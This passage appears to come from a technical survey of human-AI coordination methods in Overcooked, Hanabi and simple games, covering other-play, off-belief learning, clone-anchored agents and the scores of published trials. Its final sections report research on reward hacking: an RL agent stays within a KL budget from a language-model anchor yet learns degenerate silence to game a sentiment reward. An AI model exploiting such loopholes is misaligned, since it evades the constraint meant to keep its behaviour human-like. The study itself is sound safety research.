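The new agent has a memory, so it can base its play on what its partner has done so far. In the matching game, suppose half the pool always plays A and the other half always plays B. In a single round, the agent can only score 0.5 on average. If the game lasts ten rounds and the agent sees each result, it can guess once and then copy its partner, averaging 0.95 per round. Fictitious co-play can therefore work without prior knowledge of the human convention if the agent has time to discover it and early mistakes do little harm. Overcooked largely meets both conditions, since a collision wastes only a moment.

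In the trial, 114 people recruited online each played 20 one-minute games with a changing set of agents. They delivered significantly more soups with fictitious co-play than with BR-BC, self-play or an agent from a population of 32 that had trained together (p < 0.001 for each). Teams with the population-trained agent delivered about as many soups as teams with BR-BC, so a larger population removed at least part of the advantage that Carroll and colleagues found for BR-BC.

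BR-BC had little human data in this trial, however. Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games per kitchen and used half of that data to build BR-BC's practice partner. They compare their 12,000 steps per kitchen with the 18,000 of Carroll and colleagues, but their figure seems to count each player's steps separately. If so, they had about a third as much data as Carroll and colleagues. The trial shows that a varied pool of partners can beat a very small sample of human play, but not how the pool would compare with a larger sample.

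Experiments that removed parts of the method suggest that variety in skill was especially important. With a clone of human play as the partner, teams delivered 10.6 soups on average, but only 4.7 when the training pool lacked the untrained and half-trained versions. Reducing the pool from 32 agents to four, with all three versions of each, lowered the average only to 8.4. People in the trial spent little time moving, and an agent trained only with competent copies would never have encountered this in a partner. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from learning to keep cooking beside a slow or inactive partner. Fictitious co-play agents, like people, also used both pots almost equally, while the other agents strongly preferred one.

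The agent can only learn about behaviour that appears in the pool. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen with onions and tomatoes, in which the person wants to cook only with tomatoes. The fictitious co-play agent added onions to the person's tomato soups, which made them worthless. All its training partners had learned to maximise the same reward, and none preferred tomatoes. The paper proposes adding partners with other preferences to the pool. A designer would have to guess which preferences to include, while recordings of people would show at least the common ones.

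Later work has tried to make the pool's conventions more varied on purpose. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen. Only CoMeDi, the agent trained with this more varied pool, scored above the 3.25 that people averaged with an expert human partner, and the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045).

### Finding conventions in the rules

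Hu, Lerer and colleagues introduced other-play in 2020 to avoid arbitrary conventions from the start. It changes self-play by giving each player its own random relabelling of things that the rules treat alike, which in Hanabi are the five colours. If one player's red is the other's blue, a code such as "red means discard your first card" no longer works, so training favours signals that still work after relabelling. The agent maximises the average of J(π, φ(π)) over all possible relabellings φ, where J is the expected score and π is the agent's policy.

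Hu, Lerer and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers without talking, and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine, which scores 1 with a copy of itself but only about 0.11 on average with an agent trained separately. An agent trained by other-play chooses the tenth lever and scores 0.9, because that lever is the only one the players can pick out without labels. In the matching game, neither option can be picked out this way. Relabelling swaps A and B half the time, so every policy has an average score of ½.

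Twenty board game players averaged 9.15 points in Hanabi with a self-play agent and 15.75 with the other-play agent. The other-play agent scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two, and the share of games in which the team lost all its lives fell from 85% to 45%. Other-play may not account for all of the improvement, since this agent had also learned to predict which cards were playable. In a separate comparison, adding that task alone raised the average cross-play score of self-play agents from 2.52 to 17.65. An earlier agent, with rules a programmer had written by hand to capture human habits, had averaged about 15 points with people, roughly the same as the other-play agent.

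Relabelling removes only some arbitrary conventions. For example, hinting a card's rank to mean "play it" works however the colours are relabelled, but a different code might too. In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) prove that other-play can fail to choose consistently between equally good but incompatible solutions. They add a tie-breaking rule and prove that the result is optimal for the problem as they define it, but conclude that this definition must be wrong, because zero-shot coordination was supposed to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking.

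*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) takes a more radical approach. It trains an agent to interpret everything that has happened so far as if the players had acted at random, but to plan as if everyone will play well from now on. Because a random player's hints have no hidden meaning, the agent takes a hint of "red" to show only which cards are red. It still learns to give useful hints, since it expects its partner to use the facts in them. The resulting strategy, called level 1, is the best way to play without any conventions.

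At level 2, the agent interprets past moves as those of a level-1 player. Such a player tends to give hints about useful cards, so the agent also takes a hint as a sign that the card is useful. Each further level adds another step of this reasoning. Hu, Lerer and colleagues prove that for a given starting policy and amount of randomness in the agent's choices, each level has exactly one solution. Separate training runs should therefore reach the same policy, apart from errors in training.

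A small game shows how off-belief learning differs from self-play. Alice can see whether a hidden pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess. The team gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to let Bob see the pet. Self-play agents invent a code using the light, so those trained separately gain 10 points in about half their pairings and lose 10 in the rest. With level-1 off-belief learning, Bob learns nothing from the light, so Alice gives up the 5 points to show him the pet and the team reliably scores 5.

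In Hanabi, *Off-Belief Learning* used a clone of people from an online board game platform as a substitute for human partners:

| Agent | With itself | With separately trained agents | With the human clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

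A team can thus score nearly 21 of 25 points without any conventions, so human data can add less than one might expect. But the method can't learn anything about people that isn't in the rules of the game. When two players choose simultaneously in a single-step game, off-belief learning is identical to self-play. The paper's example has the same payoffs as the matching game. If people drive on the left, an agent has to learn that from their behaviour, either beforehand or while playing with them.

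### People don't always prefer the agent they score best with

A team's score doesn't show whether people liked playing with the AI. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had people play with both a learned agent and a rule-based one without knowing which was which. The scores showed no statistically significant difference, but people generally viewed the learned agent negatively. According to MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, its designers had trained it specifically to play with unfamiliar teammates, yet participants found it unpredictable and untrustworthy and disliked it even when the team scored well.

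*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), a larger study with 241 people, reached a similar conclusion. It included off-belief learning at levels 1, 2 and 4, alongside rule-based agents. The score a person and agent achieved together predicted the person's preferences less well than several measures taken without people, including how varied the agent's actions were and how well it played with other agents.

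In the Overcooked trial, people preferred BR-BC to the agent from the population of 32 (p = 0.003), although they delivered about as many soups with either. Human data may therefore make an agent more pleasant to work with even when it doesn't raise the score. But participants also preferred fictitious co-play to BR-BC. The paper calls the preference for fictitious co-play strong, but in the comparison with BR-BC it was only just significant (p = 0.047).

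Researchers are still working out how to measure such impressions. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) used Hanabi games to help develop questionnaires for this. Each of 94 people played two rounds with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with a learned agent.

### A common test in Hanabi

The trials above used different people, partners and scoring rules, so their results are hard to combine. The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge of 2025 tested several methods the same way. Dizdarević and colleagues released 1,858 two-player and 1,221 three-player games from the website hanab.live and kept the rest of their data private. Entrants register in advance and get one run of 1,000 games with hidden human proxies through an online interface.

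The table gives the average scores that Dizdarević and colleagues published in 2025. HDR-IPPO is their name for self-play with a penalty for acting differently from a clone. DeepSeek-R1, a general-purpose language model released in January 2025, played only 100 games in each setting.

| Agent | Hanabi games it learned from | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 | Not tested |
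| BR-BC | Released games | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious co-play | None | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-play | None | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| HDR-IPPO | Released games | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Self-play | None | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the human conventions | No special training | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No special training | 5.43 | 14.38 |
| Clone | Released games | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| BR-BC with full data | About 101,000 (two players) or 47,000 (three) | 22.59 | 18.80 |
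| Human proxies with each other | About 101,000 (two players) or 47,000 (three) | 22.76 | 20.86 |

In the two-player game, off-belief learning beat every method that used the released games, and only BR-BC with the full data did better. Off-belief learning is missing from the three-player results because Dizdarević and colleagues had no trained three-player version. Its lead might be smaller with three players. In the original off-belief learning paper's three-player tests with a clone, the method's best version averaged 14.09 and other-play averaged 12.18.

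DeepSeek-R1's lead in the three-player game is unreliable. Its median score was 18 but its average was under 15, so it must have lost all its lives in many games. With scores that uneven, the standard error over 100 games would be nearly one point, which is more than its lead over HDR-IPPO.

Fictitious co-play did much worse in Hanabi than its success in Overcooked might suggest, even with 36 agents in the pool and four versions of each. Strouse and colleagues had warned that more complex games might need an unrealistically large pool. In Hanabi, a hint can mean different things in thousands of situations, so 36 agents probably cover few of the conventions that people use. The agent also has little time to adapt, because three wrong plays end the game with a score of zero. However, the Hanabi result comes from only one training run.

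The clone of the released games scored only 2.12 points, but BR-BC reached 19.41 by using such a clone as a practice partner. HDR-IPPO, which also relied on one, did much worse than BR-BC with two players but better with three. Small amounts of human data clearly help, but the challenge doesn't show which method uses them best.

Agents in the challenge also have to predict people's moves in unseen games, and their ranking on this task is very different. The clone had the lowest cross-entropy in the two-player game, at 0.86, followed by HDR-IPPO at 0.96 and off-belief learning at 1.33. BR-BC had 10.82, so the typical probability it gave to the person's move was about one in 50,000. BR-BC may still often pick the same move as the person, because an agent that is almost certain of its own choice gets a very high cross-entropy whenever the person chooses something else. But the result confirms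 that an agent can be a good partner for the proxies and a very bad model of people.

### Why earlier results favoured human data

Off-belief learning scored lower than BR-BC when the partners were clones of people who played on board game websites. It averaged 16.76 with its clone, and the BR-BC agent of Hu, Wu and colleagues averaged 23.19 with theirs. The order was reversed in the challenge, where off-belief learning scored about four points higher than it had with its clone and BR-BC with the released games scored about four points lower.

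BR-BC's decline is the easier part to explain. Hu, Wu and colleagues had about 235,000 games, well over 100 times as many as the challenge released. Their agent also played with the same clone it had trained with, which gives any best response an advantage. In the challenge, BR-BC trained with one model and played with another. With the full data it still reached 22.59, so the amount of data probably accounts for most of the decline.

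Off-belief learning uses no human data, so its score must have risen because its partners changed. Other-play's score also rose, from 8.55 to 13.91, which suggests that the new partners are easier for strangers to play with. This is probably because the proxies are clones that have gone through further self-play and almost never lose all their lives with one another. A plain clone can play so badly after an unfamiliar move that the team loses all its lives and scores zero, even if the move was sensible.

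The communities also play differently. The hanab.live players follow the H-Group conventions, a written collection of strategies that they learn and combine, while the other clones were trained on games from a more casual website. These conventions may be closer to what off-belief learning derives from the rules. Pairing the same off-belief agent with plain clones from both websites would help separate this explanation from the previous one.

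### Are the proxies like people?

All the challenge scores depend on how well the proxies represent human partners. Dizdarević and colleagues haven't tested this directly. They leave play between the proxies and people to future work, but offer three kinds of indirect evidence.

In the first comparison with human moves, the two-player proxies' top prediction matched the person's move 63% of the time. The person's move was among their top two predictions 82% of the time and among their top four 95% of the time. The three-player proxies were less accurate, with 43% and 44% for the top prediction.

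The two proxies' playing habits were close to people's. In two-player games, people knew on average 44% of the information about a card (its colour and rank) when they played it. For the proxies, the figures were 43% and 44%. When a hint was available, people gave one on 47% of turns and the proxies on 45% and 48%. The three-player figures were similarly close.

These similarities are reassuring, but they can't show that the proxies follow human conventions. If two players agreed to swap the meanings of two hints, they could still give as many hints and know as much about their cards, but they would confuse everyone else. Accuracy is a better test because it would fall after such a swap. The proxies were somewhat less accurate than the clones they started from, so self-play moved them at least slightly away from the recorded behaviour.

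The third kind of evidence is that the proxies play well with those clones. This shows that the proxies kept most of the clones' conventions, but both come from the same data, so the proxies could share any mistakes in the clones.

The shared data could also favour some competitors. BR-BC with the full data trained with a clone built from the same games that shaped the proxies, so it would do well with the proxies even if they and the clone misrepresented people in the same way. Its score of 22.59 therefore probably overestimates how well it would score with people. There is little sign that the proxies favour agents just because they were built by the same method, since HDR-IPPO, which produced the proxies, scored well below off-belief learning when trained on the released games.

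The data probably describe experts in games that went fairly well. The released two-player games average over 23 points, while *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports an average of 17 for pairs of people on the same website. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) observed informally that online players often abandon a game once they can no longer get a perfect score, which removes many bad games from the records. The proxies may therefore have learned little about how people behave after something goes wrong, when realistic behaviour matters most to an unfamiliar partner.

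People also learn during a game. The proxies remember earlier moves, so they can respond to a strange hint, but in self-play they never had a partner with different conventions to learn from. In Overcooked, the gap between agents was smaller with real people than with clones, and Carroll and colleagues suspect this was because people worked around the self-play agents' habits. If Hanabi players do the same, the proxies exaggerate the differences between agents. But people can also become confused or give up, which would make a strange agent do worse with them than with a proxy.

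### How many games are enough?

In the two-player challenge, 54 times as much data raised BR-BC's score by 3.2 points. If the score grows with the logarithm of the number of games, BR-BC would overtake off-belief learning at about 14,000 games, but this is a rough guess based on only two measurements. In the three-player game, 38 times as much data raised the score by nearly 7 points, so human data seem to matter more there.

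The amount of human data needed varies greatly between tasks. Half an hour of driving data, which contains 18,000 decisions at ten per second, worked about as well in the simulator as 30 hours. The released two-player Hanabi games contain about 120,000 moves and were clearly not enough. Roads and the risk of collision determine most of what a driver should do, and the same few habits apply at every junction. In Hanabi, expert conventions give hints different meanings in different positions, and an agent can't infer one meaning from another unless it has learned the reasoning behind the conventions.

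Data from a single person can also help. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) describes a Hanabi agent that won a contest for partners of human players. Its developer cloned his own decisions, trained the agent with that clone, and let the agent explore variations that raised the simulated team's score. This is BR-BC with one person's data, and the paper reports that the agent's style complements human play without simply copying it. One person's habits may be easier to clone than a mixture of many people's, though the result would depend on choosing someone whose play is typical.

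A language model can also learn conventions from a written description. In the two-player game, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 5.43 points with only the state of the game, and 9.91 with a description of the H-Group conventions as well. It scored zero in at least half its games in both cases, so having the description was not enough to play well. In the three-player game, the description made almost no difference. Newer models may make better use of such instructions. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) has since tested language models on Hanabi in cross-play and fine-tuned them on records of games, which combines general knowledge from human text with data from the game.

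## When does closeness to human data fail, and what has been tried in response?

Penalizing an agent for diverging from a clone of human behaviour relies on the clone describing the people the agent will meet. The clone fails to do this when it blends several kinds of people, or when nobody has recorded the relevant behaviour. Even with a good clone, the penalty can suppress useful actions that people seldom take, and an agent can behave very strangely while its measured divergence stays small. Researchers have proposed remedies for all of these problems, but have tested only some of them with people.

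### One clone for many different people

Suppose 60% of people always play A in the matching game and 40% always play B. A clone that doesn't know whom it is imitating will play A 60% of the time, although nobody plays that way. More data won't help, because 60% is the correct average. If the agent uses this clone as both its anchor and its model of the partner, it expects A to earn 0.2 more than B, and at λ = 0.1 it plays A 92% of the time. It averages 0.92 with an A player and 0.08 with a B player.

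The clone becomes even less realistic when the game is repeated. In this example, a real person plays the same letter in all ten rounds. A clone without memory draws each move separately, so it does this in fewer than 1% of games.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, distinguishes the averaging of distinct strategies from two other problems: poor fitting of the data and the unfamiliar situations that an agent's own errors create. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. To undo the averaging, the clone needs information about which strategy a particular person is using.

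A blended anchor also makes self-play less reliable. When the anchor is 90% A, a λ above about 0.18 stops two copies from settling on B. When it is 60% A, λ has to exceed about 0.34. Drawing λ at random for each simulated player, as Diplodocus does, doesn't solve the problem either, because all the players share one anchor and differ only in how closely they follow it.

The missing information is often in the history of the game. If each person plays their own letter in 90% of rounds, the chance that a partner is a B player rises from 40% before the first round to 86% after the partner plays B once and 98% after a second B. A network that takes earlier moves as input can learn from recorded games to make this inference. The chess model Allie and the Hanabi proxies use earlier moves in this way.

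This works directly for a model of the partner, but the anchor models what a person would do in the agent's position. Seeing the partner play B makes the anchor favour B only if people in the data tended to adapt to their partners, or mostly played with others who shared their convention. History also doesn't help until the partner has done something informative. In Hanabi, the first sign that two players use different conventions may be a misplayed card.

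### Working out what kind of partner it is

Researchers can build different types of partner into training rather than hope that one network will sort people into types. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) introduced GAMMA, which trains a generative model of partners, a network that turns a short list of numbers (the latent code) into a complete style of play. Different codes produce different partners, including some whose styles fall between those in the data, and the agent trains with a new sample each time. The data can come from people or simulated agents. The paper argues that a single human proxy covers only some of the ways people play, while the generative model can capture the variety. In real-time games of Overcooked with new people, GAMMA improved on earlier methods that used simulated populations and on ones that used human data.

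An agent trained with such varied partners still has to work out which one it is facing. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) makes this an explicit step in a system called TALENTS:

1. An encoder network compresses a stretch of recorded play into a latent code, and a decoder learns to predict the player's next several actions from the code and the current situation.
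2. A clustering algorithm groups the codes into a small number of strategy types.
3. The agent trains with partners that the decoder generates from these types. It knows each partner's type and learns a suitable response to it.
4. During a real game, every type predicts the partner's next action. The agent raises the weight of types that predicted well, lowers the weight of the others, and plays its response to the type with the highest weight.

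Step 4 resembles hedge, the algorithm that piKL-hedge extends, with one addition called fixed share. After every update, the agent takes a small fraction α of the total weight and divides it equally among all the types. For example, suppose there are two types, each of which gives its own letter a probability of 90%, and a partner plays A twenty times before switching to B. With a learning rate of 1 and no sharing, the agent needs 21 plays of B before it gives the B type more weight than the A type. With α = 5%, it needs two, because the B type's weight never falls below 2.5%. The researchers tested this in Overcooked by replacing the partner halfway through a game. A version of the agent without sharing failed to adjust and earned less in the second half.

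The paper mainly compared TALENTS with GAMMA and an ordinary best response to the same simulated population. In a ring-shaped kitchen, with one of the three training populations, TALENTS averaged 596 points when paired with unfamiliar programs, GAMMA 395 and the best response 289. In a kitchen with a strict division of labour, the order reversed, with 56 points for the best response, 38 for GAMMA and 34 for TALENTS. The paper suggests that many of the generated partners there were too unhelpful for the agent to earn enough reward to learn from.

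In one study, 119 people recruited online played a four-minute round with each of the three agents. Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either alternative. People also rated TALENTS higher than the best response for trust and for how smoothly the team worked. The researchers also claim better ratings than GAMMA, but the only significant differences in ratings they report in the text are with the best response. They excluded inactive players and people who failed attention checks. The degrees of freedom in their tests suggest that the analysis included about 86 people for the scores and 64 for the ratings.

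TALENTS learned its partner types from simulated agents, so its results are evidence for inferring a partner's strategy, not for combining that inference with human data. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* notes that the same method could use human games, but that the agent can only adapt properly to people who behave somewhat like its training partners. If someone's convention fits none of the learned types, the agent will respond as if they were the nearest type, which in a game like Hanabi could be worse than using no convention.

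### A written instruction in place of recorded games

Many tasks have no large collection of human games to clone. If someone can describe the desired convention in words, a language model can turn the description into an anchor. Hu and Sadigh developed this approach, called instructRL, and illustrated it with a game named Say-Select.

In one game, two players, Alice and Bob, have five balls in front of them, each worth +1 or −1. Only Alice can see the values, and she can only say a number from 1 to 5. Bob then picks up a ball or ends the game. Any ball he picks up goes back on the table with a value of −1. The natural solution is for Bob to take the ball Alice names, and for Alice to repeat her last number when no +1 balls are left, to tell Bob to stop. But any code that links Alice's numbers to Bob's actions could work equally well, and ordinary reinforcement learning found different arbitrary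 codes in different runs.

Hu and Sadigh gave a language model the instruction "I should select the same number as my partner", along with the last number Alice had said. They used the model's probabilities for Bob's possible actions as the anchor. Bob learned by the same rule as piKL-BR, choosing the action with the highest Q + λ ln p, where p is the language model's probability for that action and λ = 0.25.

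All ten training runs reached the natural solution. The language model, which had about 6 billion parameters, couldn't have played the game alone because it couldn't work out when Bob should stop. Bob learned this through reinforcement learning, because taking a ball worth −1 lowers the reward by more than the penalty for disobeying the instruction.

In Hanabi, the language model answered yes-or-no questions about whether the instruction favoured an action, given only the partner's last move. The anchor made each approved action about 2.7 times as probable as each of the others. Since ln 2.7 is about 1, approval was worth λ points to the agent. Hu and Sadigh started with λ = 0.15 and halved it four times during training, so approval ended up worth less than 0.01 points in a game with a maximum score of 25. This small bonus was enough to produce one agent that mostly used colour hints to mean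 "play this card" and another that mostly used rank hints. Playing with copies of themselves, the two agents averaged 23.78 and 23.92 points, compared with 23.96 for an agent trained without an instruction.

The anchor doesn't have to be very accurate. With a simpler instruction, the language model answered about 3% of the questions wrongly, but the resulting agents played almost as well with the original agents as the original agents played with one another. Even flipping 10% to 15% of the answers at random made no noticeable difference. The language model queries for the whole project cost roughly $200, far less than collecting a large set of human games.

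However, these agents were not easier for strangers to play with. The ten people in the Hanabi test averaged 9.8 points with the agent trained without an instruction and 7.8 with an instructed agent whose instruction they hadn't seen. Scores rose only when people had read the instruction, so the benefit came from being able to tell them the convention in a sentence or two. The agent trained without an instruction used a mixture of colour and rank hints, which would be harder to summarise, but the experiment didn't test how people played after reading a description of its strategy.

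An anchor from a language model also depends on human data, because the model learned from human text. The method also requires situations and actions that words can describe. Hu and Sadigh point out that this rules out tasks such as setting the joint angles of a robot arm.

### Rewarding the norm instead of copying the action

Another way to supplement a clone is to look for general principles in human behaviour and reward the agent for following them. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this for a simple traffic game. One player controls a pedestrian and the other a car, and their paths cross. Both start with 50 points, lose points whenever they change speed, and gain 50 for passing first. If they collide, the car's player gets −100 and the pedestrian's player gets −150.

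The researchers recorded 3,456 games between 96 people and compared the successful ones with the unsuccessful ones. They found three regularities:

- **Predictable outcomes.** In good games, it soon becomes clear who will go first. The researchers measure this with the entropy of a network's forecast of the outcome.
- **Complementary intentions.** One player claims priority and the other yields. Each player's behaviour gets an angle from 0° (selfish) to 90° (altruistic), and in good games the two angles add up to about 90°.
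- **Awareness of advantage.** The player who is closer or faster usually goes first. The car also tends to go first when neither has a head start, since its penalty for a collision is smaller.

Yang and colleagues wrote these principles into the instructions for a language model, then trained a small, fast network to imitate the model's decisions. In a test with 24 new people, the combined score in games with this agent was nearly four times as high as with an agent based on plain instructions, and 43% above the average for two people playing each other. People's own scores were also higher with this agent than with any other.

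The principles may contribute less than these figures suggest. An agent based on an instruction to prioritise avoiding collisions came within 12% of the best combined score, so it also beat pairs of people, by about 28%. In the games between people, each player's pay depended on their rank, so players had some reason to try to beat the others as well as to raise the combined score.

A further experiment added the norms directly to the reinforcement learning reward. The agent lost reward when the outcome stayed uncertain for too long or the two angles didn't add up to 90°, and gained reward when the players' combined prospects improved. It had the highest individual and combined scores in a tournament among ten programs, but it never played with people. Yang and colleagues say the comparison with an agent that optimised only the task reward isolates the effect of the norms, but they also doubled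 the penalty on the estimated chance of a collision. The formula for the norm rewards has no separate term for awareness of advantage.

Yang and colleagues conclude that imitation can't capture the logic of human coordination, because all four of their clones did worse than the agents that used the norms. The clone trained only on the best games did worst, probably because its training data didn't include people recovering from a bad start. But a plain clone is a weak baseline, and the agent trained on the task reward alone started as a clone but had no penalty for departing from the clone's behaviour. A fairer test of explicit norms would include an agent with that penalty, which might preserve the same norms without anyone having to specify them.

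### Good moves that people rarely make

People may avoid an action because it is bad or because nobody has thought of it. A clone gives it a low probability either way, so the penalty discourages both kinds of action equally. An action that people choose one time in a thousand needs a reward advantage of 6.9λ to become as probable as one they almost always choose. At λ = 0.1 that is 0.69 points, so an agent would usually choose the normal move even if the rare one were worth half a point more.

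The formula for the best policy also limits how much reward the agent can lose this way. Let a\* be the action with the highest expected reward. Since Z contains the term τ(a\*) exp(Q(a\*)/λ), the maximum of the objective, λ ln Z, is at least

Q(a\*) − λ ln(1/τ(a\*)).

The agent's expected reward can't be lower than this, because the objective is the reward minus a penalty that is never negative. In a single decision, the penalty therefore reduces the agent's expected reward by at most λ ln(1/τ(a\*)). In the earlier example, where people chose the best of three actions 5% of the time, this limit is 0.60 at λ = 0.2, and the actual loss is 0.14. If people chose the best action only one time in a million, the limit would be 2.8.

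A designer could use this limit to choose λ by deciding how large a gain the agent must not miss. At λ = 0.05, the agent would take the one-in-a-thousand move worth half a point, but it would also take an equally rare move that only appears to be worth half a point because the partner model is wrong. The penalty depends only on how rare a move is, so no value of λ can separate a good move from one that exploits a clone's quirk when both are equally rare and appear equally valuable. Separating them requires better estimates of how real partners will respond.

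Hu and Sadigh reduced λ during training so that the anchor would guide the early choice of convention and interfere less with later improvements. Their agents kept the instructed convention. These agents started from a level-1 off-belief policy, which contains no conventions that could conflict with the instruction, and trained for a limited time. In experiments by Dizdarević and colleagues, by contrast, agents with a weak penalty drifted away from the clone they started from.

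The timing of the penalty also matters. Hu and Sadigh added the language model's preferences to an agent that had already finished training. As λ increased, the agent's score with copies of itself fell steadily, while its score with the instructed agents rose by less than 0.2 points at best. An agent that has learned one set of conventions can't switch to another by changing a few moves, because the rest of its play still depends on the old ones.

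Some of the best actions are useful only if the partner changes too. Suppose the matching game has a third letter, C, that nobody uses, and matching on C scores 1.5 instead of 1. An agent that chooses C scores nothing with a partner who plays A, so a best response to the human clone plays A even without a penalty. Copies trained together with a weak penalty might learn to play C, but they would then fail with people.

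In a repeated game, teaching the partner could still be worthwhile. If a person switches to C only after three failed rounds, the agent gives up 3 points and then gains half a point in every later round, so it breaks even after nine rounds in total. Teaching is far less worthwhile in Hanabi, where three failed plays end the game with a score of zero, and teaching other drivers a new convention by trial and error would be irresponsible.

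Announcing the convention avoids most of this problem, and the Hanabi players who read the instruction could use it immediately. But experienced players already use conventions like the ones in that experiment, so the experiment doesn't show that people would adopt an unfamiliar one. Professional Go players do study with superhuman programs, though a Go player can adopt a new move without anyone else's agreement. If people do learn better conventions from an agent, a fixed anchor eventually becomes out of date, and a penalty for leaving it would discourage the agent from using the conventions its partners now use.

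### A small divergence can hide strange behaviour

The penalty measures the agent's distance from the clone, but people care about its distance from them. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that an agent's distance from the clone can be tiny while its distance from people is infinite. Suppose people never press a certain button, and a clone presses it 1% of the time. The divergence of people from the clone is only about 0.01 nats, so the clone is excellent by the standard of behavioural cloning. An agent that copies the clone exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from people, because it sometimes presses a button they never press.

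A press 1% of the time may be harmless. The more serious problem arises when a clone with memory sees the agent behave strangely and starts to expect more of the same. Suppose a game lasts 50 turns, and the clone gives some bizarre style of play one chance in 1,000 on the first turn. Once that style has appeared, the clone expects it to continue with 95% probability on each turn. An agent that plays this way for the whole game has a total divergence of

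ln 1,000 + 49 ln(1/0.95) ≈ 9.4 nats,

or about 0.19 nats per turn. If the clone had no memory and gave the style one chance in 1,000 every turn, the total would be 345 nats. Memory helps a clone recognise what kind of person it is dealing with, but it also makes it cheap for an agent to keep up a strange style after the first turn.

Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this for an idealised imitator. The imitator considers every possible computer program as an explanation of the recorded behaviour, gives shorter programs more weight in advance, and updates the weights with Bayes' rule. This is known as Solomonoff induction. Write K(x) for the length in bits of the shortest program that describes x. Let U be the reward the agent maximises, let E be an event that has never happened before, and let v be any value below the highest the agent could expect to earn once E happens. The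 theorem states that there is a policy that earns more than v from then on, whose total divergence from the imitator is at most about

d + K(U) + K(E) + K(s) bits.

Here d is a constant, s is the product of v and the probability that the imitator's model gave to the history so far, and a bit is about 0.69 nats. The proof goes as follows:

1. Take any program that could explain the human behaviour so far.
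2. Build a second program that acts identically until E happens and then pursues the reward as effectively as it can. It needs only enough extra code to describe the reward, the event and the target value.
3. If this takes 20 extra bits, the second program starts with at least 2⁻²⁰ times the weight of the first.
4. Both programs make the same predictions until E happens, so no amount of data collected before then can change this ratio.
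5. When E happens, the imitator therefore still gives at least that small share of its probability to the reward-seeking behaviour. An agent that adopts the behaviour pays at most 20 bits, or about 14 nats, once.

More human data doesn't remove the loophole. It only makes the simplest unprecedented event slightly more complex, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

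They do not conclude that another measure of distance would be better. Total variation distance measures how much probability has moved from one set of actions to another. If the limit applied to it, the agent would move all of that probability to the actions with the highest reward, however unlikely they were under the anchor. A limit on the KL divergence at least rules out any action to which the anchor gives no probability.

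### A teacher that learns to say nothing

In their experiment, Cohen and colleagues use a language model, Mixtral, as the anchor. The agent writes the teacher's side of a conversation, and an unmodified copy of Mixtral writes the student's. Another model scores how positive each student reply sounds, from 0 to 1, and that score is the agent's reward. The researchers limited the agent's total divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats over an episode of 256 tokens (words or parts of words), and designed its network so that it couldn't exceed the limit.

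With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. Mixtral then made the student silent too. An empty reply counts as neutral and gets a reward of 0.5, and many empty replies fit into one episode, so the total reward is high. The agent used most of its budget on the first few silences, after which Mixtral predicted more silence. It also used some to switch from double to single spacing, which left room for more replies. With 10 nats, it did the same thing less consistently.

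An agent with a divergence of 10 nats could be following a pattern that the anchor, a model of human behaviour, would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. So the agent was probably further from real people than from the anchor. Making the episodes longer with the same total divergence budget lowered the average divergence per token, but the share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20. A low average divergence per token therefore doesn't ensure normal behaviour.

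Another language model compared transcripts and preferred the original Mixtral to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time and to the 10-nat agent 85% of the time. The experiment was small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because it hadn't learned to earn much reward. The results support the claim that an agent can turn an imitator towards simple, unhuman behaviour while diverging little from it. As Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment doesn't test their further claim that the policies with the highest reward tend to be simple, and their theorem concerns an imitator that no computer can run exactly.

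### What carries over to games

Cohen and colleagues worry about a setting where the reward is slightly wrong, so earning nearly the maximum is dangerous. In Hanabi, the score is exactly what the players want, but during training the agent earns it with simulated partners, and a policy that scores well with them may do badly with people. An error in the partner model can therefore cause the same problem as an error in the reward.

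Agents in games can also create unprecedented events for themselves, for example by pressing the useless button in the matching game.

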